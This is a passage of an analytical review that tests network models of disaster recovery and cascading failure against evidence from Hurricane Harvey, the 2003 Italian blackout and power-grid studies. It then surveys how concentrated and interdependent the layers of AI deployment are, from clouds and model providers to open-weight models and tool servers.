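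They compared the model with the data for each area at the end of each of 14 weeks, for a total of 28,140 comparisons. The fitted model was wrong in 2,752 of them, or just under 10 percent. A version with random thresholds was wrong in about 6,570, or 23 percent. The 750 early areas match by construction, so all the errors are among the other 1,260 areas, where the fitted model was wrong about 16 percent of the time.

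That is less impressive than it would be for a model with only a few adjustable numbers, because this one has a threshold for every area, and each area has only one recovery date to match. Suppose an area recovers in week 6 because the power company restores its electricity. Its six neighbours recover in weeks 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 8. Half of them have recovered by the end of week 4, and two thirds by the end of week 5. A threshold of 0.6 therefore makes the model area recover in week 6, even though the neighbours did not cause the real area's recovery.

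The comparison with random thresholds shows that the fitting worked, but not that the links matter. One test of the links would be to shuffle them, refit the thresholds and see whether the match gets much worse. A stronger test would be to predict recovery from a second storm that wasn't used in the fitting. Liu and Mostafavi report neither test, though they do suggest studying other hazards and regions.

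Other researchers have explained recovery without any threshold for neighbours. *Universality of population recovery patterns after disasters* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2019) tracked how displaced people returned after five disasters in Japan, Florida and Puerto Rico. For four of these disasters, the researchers estimated how many people from each community would still be away after 160 days, using housing damage, income, population, the time needed to repair infrastructure, and how many people lived in surrounding cities. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the real figures.

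Adjacent areas of Houston probably had similar flood damage and incomes, and many must have shared power lines, so they could easily have recovered at similar times without influencing one another. Yabe and colleagues do find some evidence that surroundings matter. Fewer people stayed away in the long term from communities with large cities nearby, and they suggest those cities provided help. But getting help from a large city is a different mechanism from recovering once a set share of neighbouring areas has recovered.

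The model also allows only one kind of recovery. In *Hurricane recovery gaps lie in reconnection, not local restart*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated movement within local areas from travel into them after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Movement within areas typically returned to normal in about 4.5 days after either storm. Travel from outside the affected region took about 11 days to recover after Helene, which hit inland rural areas, but only 5 after Milton, which hit the coast of Florida. With only two storms, they can't tell which of the many differences between the regions caused the longer delay.

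A model that switches each area from "affected" to "recovered" on a single date can't represent an area that is active again but still cut off. It also doesn't allow for new links, although disasters can reshape social ties, as *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties* (2026) discusses.

### How the search found recovery multipliers

In the fitted model, 1,609 areas recover by week 14 and 401 do not. To find the multipliers, Liu and Mostafavi looked for the sets of 20, 60, 101 and 201 areas whose recovery from the start would most increase the number of areas recovered by week 14. There are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 areas out of 2,010, too many to try, so they used a genetic algorithm again.

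| Areas chosen | Areas recovered with the sets from the start of the search | Areas recovered with the sets from the end of the search | Gain over 1,609 | Gain per chosen area | Gain per chosen area if none of the chosen areas would have recovered anyway and we leave them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,627 | 1,724 | 115 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 1,665 | 1,845 | 236 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 1,676 | 1,932 | 323 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
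| 201 | 1,741 | 1,998 | 389 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Some of the gain is automatic, because choosing one of the 401 areas that would not have recovered adds one to the total even if it helps no other area. Choosing an area that would have recovered anyway adds to the total only if it helps others. Liu and Mostafavi don't say how many of the chosen areas were among the 401, so the number of other areas rescued per chosen area lies between the values in the last two columns. It is about five for the set of 20. For the set of 201 it is between one and two, partly because only 12 areas in the county remained unrecovered, which left little to gain.

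Liu and Mostafavi report increases of 5.96, 13.09, 15.27 and 14.76 percent. These compare the sets at the end of the search with the sets the algorithm picked at random at the start, so they measure the benefit of choosing areas carefully rather than randomly. The 13.09 percent figure, for 60 areas, doesn't match the printed counts, which rise from 1,665 to 1,845, or 10.8 percent. A final count of 1,883 would give 13.09 percent, so the printed 1,845 may be a misprint. In that case, the gain per chosen area would be 4.6 instead of 3.9.

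The choice of areas makes a large difference in the model. The 20 areas from the start of the search added only 18 recovered areas, compared with 115 for the 20 from the end. *Network dynamics of community resilience and recovery* lists "critical recovery multipliers" among the key phenomena that network studies have revealed. In the Harvey study, though, the multipliers come from running a fitted model, and nobody has observed extra help to one neighbourhood speeding up the recovery of five others.

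If two adjacent areas recovered together because crews repaired a power line they share, sending early aid to one would not help the other. The search would still show a gain, because its calculations treat the model's links as causes.

The gain also consists entirely of areas that the model had left unrecovered. In the data, every area counts as recovered by week 14, because Liu and Mostafavi stopped following them then and gave any slower area a recovery time of 14 weeks. Some of the 401 had probably not recovered by then, while others may have recovered earlier but fit the model badly, and the data as they used them can't separate the two groups.

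The search also did not reward speed. It counted the areas recovered at week 14, so a set that brought much of the county back three weeks earlier would have scored no higher unless it also brought back areas that would otherwise have stayed unrecovered. An emergency manager would probably care about those three weeks. Adding up the recovered areas across all weeks would have been closer to what people usually mean by faster recovery.

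Liu and Mostafavi ran the search 100 times to see whether it kept finding the same areas. They report that the average difference between the sets settled below 20 for every set size. If that figure counts areas, the difference is small for sets of 201, but two sets of 20 could differ in nearly every area and still fall below 20.

### Businesses after Hurricane Ida

Sharing a border is a crude sign that one place depends on another. A restaurant may depend more on an office block across town, whose workers eat there, than on the street behind it. *Dynamics of Post-disaster Recovery in Behavior-dependent Business Networks* (2024) applies a similar recovery model to businesses on the Louisiana coast after Hurricane Ida in 2021, with links based on people's visits before the storm.

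It reports that recovery spread through this network and that retail and service businesses were the main multipliers. The multipliers differed between high-income and low-income areas, so a list of businesses to help first in one district might not suit another.

Visits may well be a better basis for links than borders. *Behaviour-based dependency networks between places shape urban economic resilience*, a study of American cities during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that these networks reveal relationships between places that physical characteristics don't fully capture. But places that share visitors can also lose and regain them through a common cause. If a flooded road keeps the same customers away from a pharmacy and a café, both will recover when the road reopens, and helping the pharmacy open early won't bring customers to the café.

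The Ida study extends the idea of multipliers to a second hurricane but doesn't test the Houston model. Its nodes, links and region are different, so we can't use it to judge whether the thresholds fitted to Harvey would have predicted recovery after Ida.

### Are recovery multipliers the most central places?

Liu and Mostafavi chose the Houston multipliers by their effect in the model and report no centrality scores for them, so the study doesn't show whether they were also the best-connected areas. In all four sets, the multiplier areas had lower incomes and larger minority populations than the other areas, and the difference was clearest in the smaller sets.

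One possible explanation is the location of the 401 unrecovered areas. Liu and Mostafavi suggest that clusters of poor areas can fail to recover after a disaster because none of them has recovered neighbours to rely on. If many of the 401 were in such clusters, the best places to start would tend to be in or near them. That would still be a good reason to send help there, but an area would be a multiplier because of its location rather than low income itself.

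A well-connected area can be a poor place to start. Suppose that every area recovers once half of its neighbours have. In the centre of town, each area has six neighbours, so helping one area gives each of its neighbours only one recovered neighbour out of six, and none of them recover. In a separate valley, eight areas lie in a row, so each has at most two neighbours. Helping any one of them is enough for the areas next to it to recover, and recovery then spreads along the row to all eight.

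Several good starting points can also make a bad set if they help the same areas. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studied how to choose the people who should get a new product first to get as many others as possible to adopt it. Its method chose people one at a time, always adding the person who would bring in the most new adopters given those already chosen. In its experiments on networks of scientific collaborators, this did much better than choosing the people with the most links or those closest to everybody else.

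They also proved that the method gets at least about 63 percent of the best possible result on average, if each person's threshold is random. The proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that a person brings in fewer extra adopters when added to a large set than to a small one. Suppose the best set of k people would bring in B adopters. Then at least one person in that set would close 1/k or more of the gap between the current total and B. The method always picks someone who closes at least that much, so after k choices the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of B, which is never more than 37 percent.

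Diminishing returns can fail when the thresholds are fixed and known. If an area needs two recovered neighbours before it can recover, helping one may achieve nothing until the other is helped too. Someone choosing one area at a time sees no benefit in helping the first neighbour and may never do it. Kempe and colleagues showed that with fixed thresholds, no efficient method can guarantee even much less than 63 percent of the best possible result, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science (P ≠ NP) is false.

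The Houston thresholds are fixed once the model has been fitted. A genetic algorithm can still find good sets of multipliers, and this one clearly beat random choice, but nobody knows how close it came to the best set. The same model might contain better multipliers, which could be more or less central than the ones it found.

*Algorithms for Influence Maximization in Socio-Physical Networks* (Gehlot, Sundaram and Ukkusuri, 2020) found the same difficulty in a model of people returning after a disaster. In the model, a household returns only when enough of the households it is tied to have returned and the infrastructure it needs has been repaired. Even if no household waits for more than two others, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result, assuming the same conjecture. If one returning neighbour is enough, guarantees are possible in some cases. The model also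 shows why aid to households and infrastructure repair need to go together, since a grant to help a family move home is wasted if the power there stays off.

Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal would break up a network. They subtracted one from each node's number of links, then scored each node by multiplying its result by the sum of the results for all nodes a set number of steps away. At a distance of one step, a node with three links, each to a node with 21 links, scores 2 × (20 + 20 + 20) = 120. A node with ten links, each to a node with only two, scores 9 × 10 = 90. The first node scores higher despite having fewer links because its neighbors have many more.

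They removed the highest-scoring node, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no giant component was left. When they instead used the usual centrality scores to remove the same number of nodes from a network of Twitter users, the giant component still held 30 to 70 percent of the users. This was partly because hubs tended to link to one another, so many of them reached the same people. Many nodes in the best sets had few links but were surrounded by hubs.

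Morone and Makse present their method as a way to start a spread as well as to stop one. *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017) explains that the two problems are exactly equivalent only if a node switches once all but one of its neighbours have switched. An area with six neighbours would then need five of them to recover first, a threshold of 0.83. The average threshold in the Houston model was only 0.345, so Morone and Makse's result gives a general reason to doubt that hubs matter most, but it doesn't show where the Houston multipliers should be.

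Guilbeault and Centola (2021), in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, studied thresholds more directly. They simulated a behaviour spreading through 74 friendship networks from American schools, where students adopted it only after a threshold number of their friends had, ranging from two to six. A single friendship between two groups can't spread such a behaviour from one to the other, even if it creates a short path between them. They devised a score that counts only connections wide enough to spread the behaviour. With a threshold of three, for example, a connection needs at least three people who can pass it on.

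The behaviour reached more people when it started from the students highest on this score than when it started from the top students on five standard scores, including number of links, betweenness and a version of Morone and Makse's score. When one friend was enough for a student to adopt the behaviour, every method reached the whole school. So the centrality score matters most when nodes switch only after several neighbours have, as many areas in the Houston model do.

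Guilbeault and Centola also used records of a microfinance programme in 43 Indian villages. After a household joined, its neighbours were more likely to join if the household scored highly on the new measure. This evidence is observational, so similar households living near each other could explain part of the result. The result held, however, after they controlled for recorded social and economic differences.

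Their score is a kind of centrality, so an area's position in the network can be a good guide to where to start recovery, provided the score reflects how recovery spreads. Counting links or shortest paths in effect assumes that one recovered neighbour is enough for an area to recover.

Some results favour the standard scores. *Enhancing robustness of coupled networks under targeted recoveries* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2015) used centrality to choose a few nodes to protect while coupled networks were being repaired. This greatly reduced the risk that new cascades would undo the repairs. But protecting important nodes during repairs is a different task from choosing which failed nodes to repair first.

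In a contrasting example, Wang and colleagues simulated increasingly heavy flooding and identified the intersections whose loss finally broke up the road network. In the Chinese province of Sichuan, these intersections had few links and low betweenness, so a score based on either measure before the flood would have missed them. They were on relatively high ground but close to a river, so they stayed open as other routes flooded, becoming the last connections between large parts of the network.

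A simple, direct test for Houston would be to start the fitted model with the 20 areas that have the most links or the highest betweenness, then compare the number of areas that recover with the 1,724 that the search achieved. This would show whether the model's multipliers are unusually central, but not whether helping those areas works in reality.

### Repair when two networks need each other

When two networks depend on each other, a repair can fail because the repaired node still lacks something it needs. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) adds repairs to the model of paired power stations and computers. In this model, a station repaired in the middle of a failed region fails again at the next step because it is still cut off from the giant component, the largest connected part of the network.

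A pair of failed nodes could therefore be repaired only if each partner was next to the working part of its own network. Each such pair had a fixed chance of repair at every step. As the working part grew outwards, new pairs became eligible for repair.

Both networks either recovered completely or collapsed, depending on whether the chance of repair was high enough. In one example, each node had five links and each eligible pair had a 50 percent chance of repair per step. Everything eventually recovered if 39.2 percent of the nodes survived the first failure, but everything failed if only 39.1 percent did. Close to that boundary, repairs and new failures nearly balanced for many steps.

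Di Muro and colleagues' repairs favoured well-connected nodes, even though they did not choose nodes by centrality, because nodes with more neighbours were more likely to be next to the working part of the network. This reason would not apply if nodes could run in isolation. For example, a hospital with its own generator and water supply is worth repairing even if everything around it is still down.

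Dependence can also slow repairs without causing any new failures. A flooded road doesn't cut off anybody's electricity, but it can stop a crew from reaching a broken power line. Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, call this recovery coupling. In their model, the rate of repair is

r × (1 − a(1 − y)),

where r is the normal rate, y is the share of the nearby supporting network that works, and a is the strength of the coupling, between 0 and 1. Suppose crews normally repair ten faults a day and half of the nearby roads are closed. With no coupling they still repair ten, and with full coupling they repair five.

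To look for this effect, they collected records of more than five million power cuts in the United States in 2019. For most power companies, repairs rose in proportion to faults 95 percent of the time. During major storms and other large disruptions, repairs fell short of that proportion. In their simulations, full coupling reproduced the shape of this shortfall, but weaker coupling did not.

A shortage of crews could also slow repairs in a storm. To separate the two explanations, Danziger and Barabási examined Tropical Storm Imelda, which hit the Houston area in September 2019. Within ten hours, crews had fixed more than 95 percent of the faults over 30 kilometres from a flooded road, but only 60 percent of those within 5 kilometres of one. Faults far from flooded roads took no longer to repair than on days without a storm, so a general shortage of crews was not the main problem.

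This is better evidence of dependence than the fit of the Houston recovery model, because it compares places that the same storm affected differently. It still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the roads, because power equipment near a flooded road may also have flooded and so needed longer repairs. Records of when each crew set out and arrived would help separate travel delays from harder repairs.

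If two networks each depend on the other for repairs, the model has two stable outcomes. After a small shock, the networks help each other recover. After a large enough one, neither works well enough to support repairs to the other, and both stay down, even at repair rates that would have kept them running before the shock. Something similar happened after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when flooded roads kept crews from reaching some power faults, and some of those roads could not be drained because their electric pumps had no power.

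Such a loop changes which repair is best to make first. A portable generator for one road pump might reopen the road and let crews restore power to a whole district, even if neither the pump nor the road is central in its own network. During Imelda, flooded roads in downtown Houston slowed repairs only slightly, while those in the north-east of the city and in Beaumont, a smaller city to the east, caused severe delays.

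## How network models fared against real power grids

Researchers have applied network models to power grids for more than two decades. Engineers know the physics of grids well, so they can often tell why a model is wrong.

### The 2003 blackout in Italy

At 3:01 a.m. on 28 September 2003, current jumped from a heavily loaded Swiss power line to a tree, and the line shut down. By 3:28 almost all of mainland Italy and Sicily had lost power.

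This blackout became the standard example in the theory of interdependent networks. Buldyrev and colleagues write that the shutdown of power stations made nodes in an internet network fail, which "in turn caused further breakdown of power stations". They illustrate this with a model, drawn on a map of Italy with real locations, in which each internet server depends on the nearest power station. In the model, removing one station starts a cascade that passes back and forth between the networks until both break up.

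UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, carried out the official investigation, and its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives a different account. When the first line shut down, its load moved to other lines, and a second Swiss line began to carry about 110 percent of its rated current. The line could safely carry that much for only about 15 minutes, but the Swiss operators didn't know that. Ten minutes after the first failure, they phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but the cut was too small. The second line overheated, probably sagged, and shut down at 3:25 after another flashover to a tree. Within about 12 seconds, the overloaded grid had separated from Italy.

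Italy had lost about 6,600 megawatts of imports, roughly a quarter of its demand. All the generators in a connected grid turn in step and slow down together when demand exceeds supply. Automatic devices disconnected about 10,900 megawatts of demand to stop the slowdown. But generators producing about 7,500 megawatts also shut down, many because the voltage or frequency had left their safe range. The system collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003 blackout*, also attributes the collapse to the sudden loss of all imports and to automatic disconnections that were too small to restore the balance.

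The first part of this sequence resembles the overload model, since each failed line shifted its load onto others. The second part doesn't fit any of the four mathematical models well, because a generator that shut down lowered the frequency for every other generator in Italy, near or far. A map of neighbouring stations would not have shown which generators were at risk.

UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout: the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the second overload, the instability that followed, and the trees near the lines. None of these is a failure of the communication network. The call to Rome went through, but the operators asked for too little.

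At 6:31, three hours into the blackout, a telecommunications outage prevented operators at the control centre in Rome from monitoring the grid around Florence and northern Rome. A second outage affected Naples and Palermo at 8:50. Crews had to travel to some substations to operate the switches. UCTE judges that the first outage had little effect on how long the restoration took, but that the second made it harder to coordinate repairs in the south.

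Buldyrev and colleagues cite *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) as their source on the Italian blackout. That paper reports that communication failures hampered the restoration, but it simulates damage in only one direction, from the electricity grid to the internet network that links Italian research institutions. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) adds that grid operators generally use their own control networks, not the public internet, and that most nodes in those networks have batteries. It concludes that communication failures made the blackout longer, not that they made it spread further.

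There is good evidence that the blackout disrupted communications and that this slowed some repairs, much like the recovery coupling that Danziger and Barabási found between flooded roads and power cuts. But there is no comparable evidence that communication failures shut down more power stations, which a back-and-forth cascade would require.

Havlin and colleagues' review and *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) both still repeat the story of the Italian blackout, although the 2013 paper's own analysis found that the Italian network was robust to total failure, with some very vulnerable parts. The blackout is weak evidence that the mathematics describes power grids, though this doesn't make the mathematics itself wrong.

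An earlier incident shows that the outcome of a failure can depend heavily on factors that a map of the grid leaves out. On 20 May 1993, a series of line failures separated most of Italy from the European grid and left it about 4,100 megawatts short. That time, the automatic disconnections stabilised the frequency, and there was no general collapse. UCTE says the main difference in 2003 was the additional instability during the separation.

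### Where the restoration started

The restoration also bears on whether repairs should start at the most central places. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start up, so Italy's restoration plan begins with 24 hydroelectric and gas-turbine units that can start without grid power, and with neighbouring countries' grids if those are still working. Operators reconnected the first line to a neighbouring country at 3:46, 18 minutes after the collapse. Nearly all of the north had power by 8:00, the centre by about noon and the rest of the mainland by 17:00. Several attempts to restart Sicily's grid on its own failed, so the island had to wait for power from the mainland.

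These starting points were useful because they could work while everything around them was down, or because they were connected to a grid that was still running. Neither property depends on having many links. UCTE also notes that 31 thermal units tried to stay running by powering only their own equipment, and only eight succeeded. If more had, the blackout might have been shorter.

### Do maps identify the critical substations?

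Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether a map of a grid is enough to find its weak points. They used data on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes, and a standard test grid. They removed up to ten nodes from each, chosen at random or by number of links, betweenness or power flow.

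Hines and colleagues measured the damage in three ways. The first was the average number of steps between nodes. The second was connectivity loss, the share of generators that the average node can no longer reach. If a grid has ten generators and the average node can reach seven, the loss is 30 percent. Both can be calculated from a map of the grid alone. For the third, they simulated the flow of power and recorded how much demand the grid could no longer meet. Only this measure accounts for overloads far from the failed nodes.

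The most critical nodes differed across the three measures. Removing the nodes with the highest betweenness increased the distance between nodes most, and removing those with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss. Removing the nodes that carried the most power caused the largest simulated blackouts. Removing ten of those cut off 72 percent of demand on average, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes and 5 percent for the ten that carried the least power.

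The last figure is relevant to a dispute that had reached the American government and press. Wang and Rong had used a map-based model to argue that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures. Hines and colleagues found no sign of this, though they measured load differently.

Across individual simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was only 0.48. In simulations that removed nodes by betweenness, it was 0.14. Connectivity loss roughly indicated the smallest blackout to expect, but many simulations with connectivity loss below 10 percent ended in very large blackouts.

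Centrality was still useful for identifying important substations. Removing nodes with many links or high betweenness caused much larger blackouts than removing random ones, and Hines and colleagues recommend protecting substations that score highly on links, betweenness or power flow. A map of the grid can therefore help identify candidates for protection, but ranking them correctly requires knowing how the power flows. The study compared simple models with a more detailed one, and real blackouts could differ from both.

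### When more coupling lowers the risk

Korkali and colleagues made a similar comparison using a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and four other network layouts of the same size. Watts's threshold model and a power-flow model ranked the five in nearly the same order, with the regular lattice and the Polish grid among the most fragile and the network with large hubs the most robust. But the threshold model was a poor guide to how much damage each network could take. It made the Polish grid look much safer than the power-flow model did, and it showed a rapid change from survival to collapse as the initial damage increased, whereas the change in the power-flow model was gradual.

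Next, they added a communication network by copying the grid's layout and moving 10 percent of the links at random. They connected some share of the power nodes to their counterparts. They then disabled 5 percent of the nodes and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. In the percolation model of Buldyrev and colleagues, connecting more nodes always made the system more fragile.

The other three models included power flow and a control centre. Every simulated minute, the centre collected data from the nodes it could reach and worked out the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines. The models differed in how failures spread between the networks.

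| Model | If power fails at a node | If communications fail at a node | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Its communications fail | Its power fails | More fragile |
| "Vulnerable" | Its communications fail | Its generators and customers lose their connection to the grid | More fragile |
| "Intermediate" | Its communications may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | The control centre can't see or adjust it, but it keeps running | More robust |
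| "Ideal" | Its communications keep working | Does not arise | More robust |

The result reversed because of the assumption in the third column, about what happens to a node that loses communications. The control centre can relieve overloads in both models. In the "vulnerable" model, coupling still does harm because a node that loses communications also loses power. In the "intermediate" model, that node is left roughly where it would have been with no communication link at all, so coupling has little downside and the control centre's help makes it worthwhile. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, points to the same assumption: coupling makes a smart grid more robust if a power station keeps running when its control unit fails, and less robust if it doesn't.

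Korkali and colleagues call the "vulnerable" model extreme and unrealistic, because engineers design grids to avoid that kind of dependence. But the control centre they model is probably too good. It always finds the best cuts for the data it has, whereas the operators in 2003 asked for too small a cut even though their phone line worked. The models also leave out the harm a control centre could do by acting on false data.

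In these simulations, the best amount of coupling was always either none or the maximum. In the load-shedding model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, an intermediate amount was best, and it cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70 percent. Advice about how closely to connect two systems therefore depends heavily on the model used.

### A small set of weak lines

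Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated the grid of the United States and southern Canada under 46 sets of conditions that varied by year, season and demand. They disabled three lines at random, calculated how the power would reroute, and let overloaded lines heat up until they failed.

The study distinguished lines that failed themselves, usually through overload, from lines that lost power only because others had failed. The second kind of failure was almost four times as common. Only 10.8 percent of lines ever failed themselves, and about 2 percent of lines accounted for 85 percent of those failures. Far fewer lines were vulnerable under any one set of conditions. In Texas, the average was 48 out of about 7,600.

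Large cascades, which cut off at least 300 megawatts of demand, tended to start closer to these vulnerable lines than small ones did. Yang and colleagues compare this to Watts's threshold model, where large cascades tend to start next to nodes that tip easily.

The vulnerable lines were central in the sense that almost all of them lay in the core of the grid, which is what remains after repeatedly removing every node that has only one line. This process strips away the dead-end branches, where lines almost never failed through overload because they offer no alternative route for power from elsewhere. Within the core, only 7 to 19 percent of lines were vulnerable, depending on how deep in the core they lay.

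The set of vulnerable lines also changed with the conditions. Many were vulnerable under more than one set of conditions, but few under all of them. The average size of a cascade varied by a factor of ten to a hundred, so losing the same three lines could be harmless one day and cause a large blackout another.

Yang and colleagues suggest upgrading lines that have failed in the past, but not lines that only lost power, which may have nothing wrong with them. They warn that the upgrades could create new weak lines elsewhere. They checked their simulated cascade sizes against outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs transmission lines in the north-western United States. The comparison supports the model's range of cascade sizes, but it doesn't confirm that the model identifies the right lines as weak.

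### A laboratory system that follows the theory

The abrupt collapse predicted for interdependent networks occurs in at least one physical system. Bonamassa and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had seen it in layers of superconducting material that exchange heat. A superconductor carries current without resistance as long as it stays cold enough. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains why the material behaves as the theory predicts. Current can cross the material without resistance only if there is an unbroken path of superconducting segments, much as a node in the theory needs a connection to the giant component. A segment that stops superconducting gives off heat, which can make other segments fail, so the heat acts as a dependency link.

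Yadid and colleagues then used a simulation calibrated to the experiments to vary how far the heat travelled. The material changed state gradually when the heat stayed close to its source and abruptly when it travelled further. The material was most sensitive at intermediate distances, as Li and colleagues had found for lattices with dependency links of medium length.

Even here, the lattice model's prediction about long links failed. Long dependency links usually make the lattices less stable, but long-range coupling sometimes helped the simulated material stay superconducting as it warmed. The results differ because a dependency link in the model is equally strong whatever its length, whereas heat that spreads further is weaker at each point it reaches.

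The simulated material could also recover, unlike nodes in the original theory. When the material cooled, a segment that became superconducting again stopped heating its neighbours, which helped them recover too. One segment's recovery therefore caused others through a known mechanism. Nobody has yet shown this for the recovery multipliers in Houston.

The theory predicted the superconductors' behaviour well because its rule for how one failure causes another was close to the real one. But in Korkali and colleagues' more realistic simulations, coupling a grid to its control network had the opposite effect to the one the theory predicted. The error came from the theory's assumption that a power station stops when its communications do, so an accurate map of the network would not have corrected it. Before applying a network model to AI services, we would need to know what each service does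 when something it is linked to fails.

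## What is known about how AI deployments depend on each other

A deployed AI system depends on several layers of hardware, software and services, and other organisations usually run most of them. The table starts with the layers furthest from the user.

| Layer | What happens downstream when it fails | Can a substitute take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | If a data centre fails, everything running only there stops. If a chip factory stops, existing systems keep running but can't expand. | Another data centre can, if it has spare chips. A new chip factory takes years to build. |
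| Cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) | Customers lose whatever they run only in that region. | Another region can, if the customer has already copied its data and software there. |
| Model provider | Agents that call its models stop. | Another provider often can, but its models may behave differently. |
| Routing service (forwards requests to different models) | Agents lose access to models that are still running. | The customer can call the providers directly, if it has accounts with them. |
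| Software package | New installations fail, while installed copies keep working. | An older version often can. Switching to a different package may mean rewriting code. |
| Open-weight base model (one that anybody can download and adapt) | If its developer withdraws it, existing copies and adapted versions keep working. If it has a flaw, they may share it. | Another base model can, but developers have to adapt it again. |
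| Tool server (connects agents to data or software) | Agents lose that tool. | Only if another server offers the same data or function. |
| Other agents | Agents waiting for their output get stuck. | A new copy can, if it has access to the old one's files and memory. |

Some AI suppliers can disappear without any immediate effect, whereas a power line that fails stops carrying current at once. If a developer deletes a software package, companies that have installed it still have their copies, but those copies also contain any security flaw in the package. The same link can therefore be harmless in one kind of failure and dangerous in another, so a network model has to specify which kind of failure it describes.

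### How concentrated the layers are

The broadest public map shows which organisations deal with one another. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web month by month for documents about 36 model developers, then used a language model to extract the relationships in each document. The map they analysed covers November 2022 to October 2026 and has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. A relationship that appears in several months counts once for each month.

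Which company is most important on this map depends on the measure. Google has the most links and the highest betweenness. OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which favours organisations with links from other high-scoring ones, and Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps. Cen and colleagues also used a score that places suppliers above their customers. The chip manufacturer TSMC came first on that score, although it was not among the 15 organisations with the most links.

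Many of the links are investments or partnerships, and a supply relationship may not be a dependency link either. For example, Microsoft supplies cloud computing to OpenAI and puts OpenAI's models in its own products, but its data centres can presumably run without those models. An OpenAI outage would then disable some Microsoft products without shutting down the computers that OpenAI uses, so the two companies probably don't form the kind of loop that a back-and-forth cascade needs.

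Amazon had 26 percent of worldwide business spending on cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, as Haranas reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined 61 percent was slightly below the 63 percent that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives for a year earlier. These figures cover all cloud services, not just AI, and don't show how much of each company's business depends on a single region.

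Two providers can also share a cloud. OpenAI offers its models on several clouds, including Google's. A customer who uses OpenAI's models through Google's cloud and keeps one of Google's own models as a backup could lose both in one cloud outage.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reported that three companies dominate the market for models and that most application developers keep a backup provider. But a customer's dependencies may change even if the customer does nothing. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that a provider can change which version of a model a name refers to, send requests to a different model, or withdraw a model.

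Many companies host the same open-weight models, which seems to make these models easier to replace. But *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which used data from late 2025, found that the hosts differed in speed, in how much text they accepted, in compatibility with other software and in how they reported errors. A backup host might reject a 300-page contract that an agent's usual host accepts.

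Demand for these models also shifts quickly. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a routing service. Meta's share of traffic to each month's ten most-used open models fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later. Zero means only that Meta had no model in the top ten, but a list of critical open models from early 2025 would still have been badly out of date within a year.

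*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) maps 13,486 software packages related to language models and 28,704 dependencies between them. About a quarter of the packages had no links to any others in the map, while the five most connected averaged 1,207 dependents each. More than 1,300 packages depend directly or indirectly on transformers, a package developers use to train and run models.

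Hu and colleagues also traced known security flaws through the network. A critical flaw potentially affected an average of 142 packages in the second layer of dependencies and 238 in the third at its peak. These counts are upper limits, since a package can depend on a flawed one without using the faulty part.

Base models and the models developed from them form family trees. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, only two of which have descendants of their own. The links come from labels in each model's public description, so a link is missing wherever a developer leaves out the parent's name.

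Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that the share of newly adapted versions based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. A flaw in Qwen could therefore appear in many other models, although adapting a model might remove it. In these counts, a hobbyist's experiment has the same weight as a model that a bank uses every day.

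Agents often reach tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside data and software. For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 public servers in June 2025 and reached 76. Of these, 65 (86 percent) were on the network of one company, Cloudflare. This suggests that a Cloudflare outage would cut agents off from most public tools.

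But 56 of the 76 servers came from one hosting platform, Smithery, because Sohail tried 150 of its servers and only 29 from the protocol's official directory. All 56 probably use Cloudflare, because they share a web domain. If so, only 9 of the other 20 servers (45 percent) use it, and much of the measured concentration comes from the choice of sample.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) collected the code of 6,137 tool servers and found that over two thirds came from three marketplaces. This shows where developers publish their servers, which may not be where they run them.

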